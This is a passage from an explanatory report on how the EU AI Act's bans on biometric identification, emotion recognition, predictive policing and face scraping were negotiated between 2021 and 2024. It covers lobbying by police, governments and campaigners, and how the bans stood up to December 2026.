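The mandate defined a publicly accessible space as any place accessible to the public, "publicly or privately owned", whatever its capacity, so the bans on biometric identification clearly covered shopping centres and stadiums. The ban on retrospective identification applied only to recordings of publicly accessible spaces, so it did not cover footage from inside a private home.

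The adopted ban on emotion recognition mentioned only emotions and did not use the defined term, which also covered thoughts, states of mind and intentions. A company selling a lie detector to border guards could have argued that the ban did not apply because its product inferred an intention to deceive rather than an emotion. The drafts had already left the status of such devices unclear.

Only one ban in the mandate's Article 5, the clause on emotion recognition, mentions border management. The European Conservative wrongly reported that the committees had banned AI for border security altogether.

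The bans also differed in which activities they covered. For predictive policing, scraping and emotion recognition, the mandate prohibited both putting a system on the market and using it. For live identification it prohibited only the use, as the Commission had, so a company could still have sold the equipment. The mandate did extend the Act to EU-based companies that supplied systems "referred to in Article 5" outside the EU, much as the negotiators had wanted in February. That would probably have stopped exports of predictive policing software, but it is doubtful that it would have stopped exports of live facial recognition systems, because Article 5 did not prohibit selling them.

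## Pressure from police, governments and campaigners, and what became law

At a meeting of justice and home affairs ministers in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, some governments asked to cover police use of AI in a separate law instead. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, the second of whom attended the meeting, report that these governments saw police work as unlike other public administration. The governments also pointed to data protection, where the EU had given the police their own directive alongside the general regulation. Too few other governments agreed, so police forces that wanted more freedom had to look for exceptions within the Act.

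### The police network

The best-documented police effort to influence the Act came from the European Clearing Board, a network of police officials from EU and Schengen countries. Senior officers set it up in 2020 to give national forces a say in Europol's work on new technology. Its Strategic Group on AI also lobbied governments about the Act, according to *Building the infrastructure*, part of an April 2025 report by Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation that monitors policing in Europe. The group met at least 19 times between the Act's proposal and its adoption, and the Act was on the agenda every time but one. France and the Netherlands jointly led the group in 2023.

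The agenda for 21 March 2023, released to Statewatch (2023), dates from when the co-rapporteurs were still revising their unpublished drafts. In it, the organisers asked the group to concentrate on proposed bans on biometric categorisation, predictive policing and face scraping, and on the removal of the police exceptions for live identification. The article numbers match those in the Parliament's drafts, so the organisers had either seen the drafts or read a detailed account of them, such as the one on Covington's blog.

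The agenda also lists emotion recognition as high-risk, so the co-rapporteurs had probably not yet proposed to ban it by 21 March, about five weeks before the deal of 27 April. It does not include a ban on retrospective identification either, which fits Euractiv's report that the groups added that ban in the deal.

What the group achieved is less clear. A document from the EU's Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which Europol hosts, credits it with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch could not verify this from the papers it obtained, and officials have a reason to praise their own network. If the claim refers to the position the Council adopted in December 2022, governments had agreed those changes before the Parliament's drafts leaked.

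Very little is on record about police lobbying members of the Parliament directly. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* notes that Europe's police chiefs publicly called for exemptions in May 2022, and a year later Biometric Update reported that members expected resistance from police forces. But Statewatch's account of the Strategic Group describes lobbying of governments and mentions no meeting with a member. In June 2023 the group discussed what the Parliament's compromise text meant for its own position paper, which shows interest in the text but is not evidence that the group influenced it.

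The EPP's law enforcement faction wanted much the same exceptions as the police, but Statewatch does not connect the two in its account. EDRi pointed instead to press reports that the EPP was courting conservative voters before the 2024 European elections. Courting voters can explain at most the timing, since some EPP members had already tried in 2021 to delete a call for a ban.

### The case against the bans

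In an article completed after the June vote, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas argue that without live identification, police would lose a way to prevent terrorist attacks and find missing people, especially children. They describe retrospective identification as a long-standing and successful forensic tool, and warn that waiting for a judge's permission could let a suspect escape or an attack go ahead.

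The argument about lost time is the most specific, but an emergency procedure like the Commission's for live identification would largely answer it. The authors give no example of an investigation that failed because a judge took too long, or of a child found by live facial recognition. They also defend emotion recognition without answering the Parliament's objection that faces and bodies are poor evidence of what people feel.

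A former UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner also warned that the Parliament's "blanket ban" on facial recognition in public could compromise public safety (Jacques, 2023, *EU's landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*).

EDRi replied that the EPP's claims about public safety were vague and that the security industry had no public evidence for its claims. It also argued that exceptions that sound narrow are wide in practice. Under the Commission's text, it wrote, police could have used cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. Trafficking in endangered plants is on the European Arrest Warrant list, but the Commission's other conditions would have limited such searches.

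Police based their case on individual searches, such as one for an abducted child, while campaigners objected to the permanent cameras and software that any such search requires.

### What the campaigners asked for and got

The campaign for the bans was much more public. Reclaim Your Face wanted to end both live and retrospective identification in public spaces. EDRi counted about eighty organisations behind it. EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023), published on 11 May, gave the number of individual supporters as "tens of thousands", but by late June EDRi's figure was a quarter of a million.

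Other coalitions focused on policing and borders. In March 2022 the European Criminal Bar Association published a joint call to ban predictive and profiling AI in law enforcement and criminal justice (ECBA 2022). In December 2022 more than 160 organisations signed Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, a joint statement on migration.

The mandate gave these groups most of what they wanted on biometrics and policing. Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* welcomed the bans on live identification, most retrospective identification, predictive policing and face scraping. EDRi was disappointed by the police exception for recorded footage. It also thought it incoherent to ban emotion recognition as pseudoscience in four areas but allow it everywhere else.

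Campaigners got much less on migration. They had asked for bans on systems that flag migrants as a risk and on forecasts used to stop people from reaching the EU. Amnesty International noted in May that both bans were missing, and in June the full Parliament rejected a further attempt to prevent what EDRi called digital pushbacks. Members did add border surveillance and migration forecasting to the high-risk list, and they brought the EU's migration databases within the Act's scope.

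Tudorache argued that the text protected people on the move, and its ban on emotion recognition did cover border management. But a border agency could still have used software to score an asylum seeker as a security risk if the software met the high-risk requirements.

### How much credit the campaign deserves

EDRi said the Parliament had heeded civil society's demands, and called the June vote the biggest achievement so far for supporters of Reclaim Your Face. On 8 November 2022, campaigning organisations from ten EU countries had met MEPs from The Left, S&D, the Greens and Renew to discuss a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance. According to Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU's AI Act doesn't satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance*, which drew on Patrick Breyer's account, the MEPs present would not approve the Act without such a ban.

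That is better evidence of contact than anything on record for the police. It is weaker evidence that the contact changed minds, because most of Renew had already come to support a ban on live facial recognition by September.

The migration campaign had about twice as many organisations behind it as Reclaim Your Face, but MEPs still refused its main demands. The EU's data protection authorities had called for the bans on biometrics and predictive policing in June 2021, before most of the bargaining began, and this may have helped those bans more than signatures did.

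Campaigners probably helped to keep a ban on retrospective identification on the table, but the April trade with the EPP secured it.

### The governments' turn

The governments had more power than either lobby, because the Act could not pass without the Council's approval. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) of Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, reported on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors.

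As early as November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, eight governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Romania, supported the French position.

The minutes from autumn 2023 show the governments going through the Parliament's bans almost one by one. In October Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool. Spain was already using such software and, as holder of the Council's presidency, was negotiating for all the governments. A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban. Denmark wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate and limited to cases with a risk of discrimination. Seven governments, including France, Italy and Hungary, wanted to let police use live identification for more offences,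 and Greece asked to exempt prisons and border zones from the ban.

France also wrote to the Council on 24 November about biometric categorisation. It wanted police to be able to use a visible sign of religion or political opinion, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

EDRi noted that the German and Austrian governments had openly disagreed with the Council's wide exceptions for biometric surveillance. Campaigners tried to widen this split. Their letter of 28 November, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), asked the Council for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public.

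The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks. The German news site netzpolitik later published the text that the Council put on the table, in Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*. The Council wanted:

- live identification by police for three purposes, one of them finding suspects in 19 listed types of crime;
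- retrospective identification as a high-risk use, with no ban;
- a ban on emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons;
- a predictive policing ban that applied only when police put someone under criminal investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion or meaningful human assessment.

The Council accepted the ban on face scraping.

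The Parliament's side was divided that night. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that Tudorache and S&D group leader Iratxe García Pérez, whose party governed Spain, seem to have supported the Council's demands for at least part of the talks. Benifei opposed those demands. The Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans, and the three institutions reached a deal on 8 December.

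### What became law

The table compares the mandate with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Practice | Mandate, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for law enforcement only, with exceptions for certain victims and missing people, threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in 16 types of crime |
| Retrospective identification in public | Banned, except for authorised police searches over a specific serious crime | Not in Article 5; high-risk, with extra conditions for police |
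| Emotion recognition | Banned in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Banned when based on profiling, personality traits, location or past offences | Banned when it predicts a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Face scraping | Untargeted scraping banned | Untargeted scraping banned |

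The Parliament won some limits on live identification. The final law drops arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods from the Council's list of offences. In an emergency, police must ask for approval within 24 hours of starting a search, instead of the 48 the Council had proposed. But the final wording is looser than the Council's demands in two places. It adds the search for missing persons to the permitted uses, and it lets an independent administrative authority give approval instead of a judge.

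The full Parliament voted down the EPP's three exceptions for live identification in June, but its negotiators accepted all three six months later. The ban again applies only to law enforcement, so Article 5 does not stop a shopping centre from using live facial recognition, although data protection law may.

Either the rules on recorded footage changed after the deal or the first accounts of it were too optimistic. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the deal, reported that police could search only for suspects of serious crimes. The final Act requires a search to be linked to a criminal offence of any severity, the threat of one, or a specific missing person. Police can request approval up to 48 hours after they start, and they need no approval to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. These two provisions address most of the complaint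 about lost time.

The emotion recognition clause follows the Council's text almost word for word. EDRi called the clause illogical because it left out policing and borders, where EDRi thought the technology did the most harm.

The Parliament got more on predictive policing than the Council's list offered, since the Act bans certain predictions and the sale of software for making them. The word "solely" accounts for much of the ban's narrowness, because a tool that also weighs evidence of a person's actual conduct can fall outside it. A map of streets where burglaries are likely can also fall outside, because the clause concerns the risk posed by an individual. The final text also drops administrative offences. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the clause does not entirely prohibit crime prediction. Maggiore and colleagues go too far when they write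 that the Act allows these systems as long as a human oversees them, because oversight alone does not make a prohibited prediction legal.

France got much of what it wanted outside these five practices. The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover police categorising biometric data, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Maggiore and colleagues fear that police could use this exclusion to monitor protests. The word "exclusively" should make that difficult for an ordinary police system, but governments will be the first to decide what counts as national security. Greece also partly got what it wanted, because the preamble excludes prisons and border control from publicly accessible spaces.

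### The bans in December 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on them two days later, and eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, reports that the guidelines recommend interpreting the bans case by case. Companies that violate the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Enforcement has been slower. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, states that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that governments were still designating the responsible authorities. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience of it, which is a reason to wait but doesn't show that the bans are working.

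Governments have kept pressing on behalf of the police. In a letter led by Ireland in January 2026, 23 member states asked that the Commission's guidelines on the Act not undermine law enforcement, according to *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left the bans from the 2023 negotiations unchanged but added one to Article 5. It bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

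The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Omnibus also postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, which moves them to December 2027. Those uses include retrospective identification, emotion recognition by police and individual crime prediction outside the narrow ban. Until then, police can use these systems without meeting those requirements, although data protection law and national law still apply.
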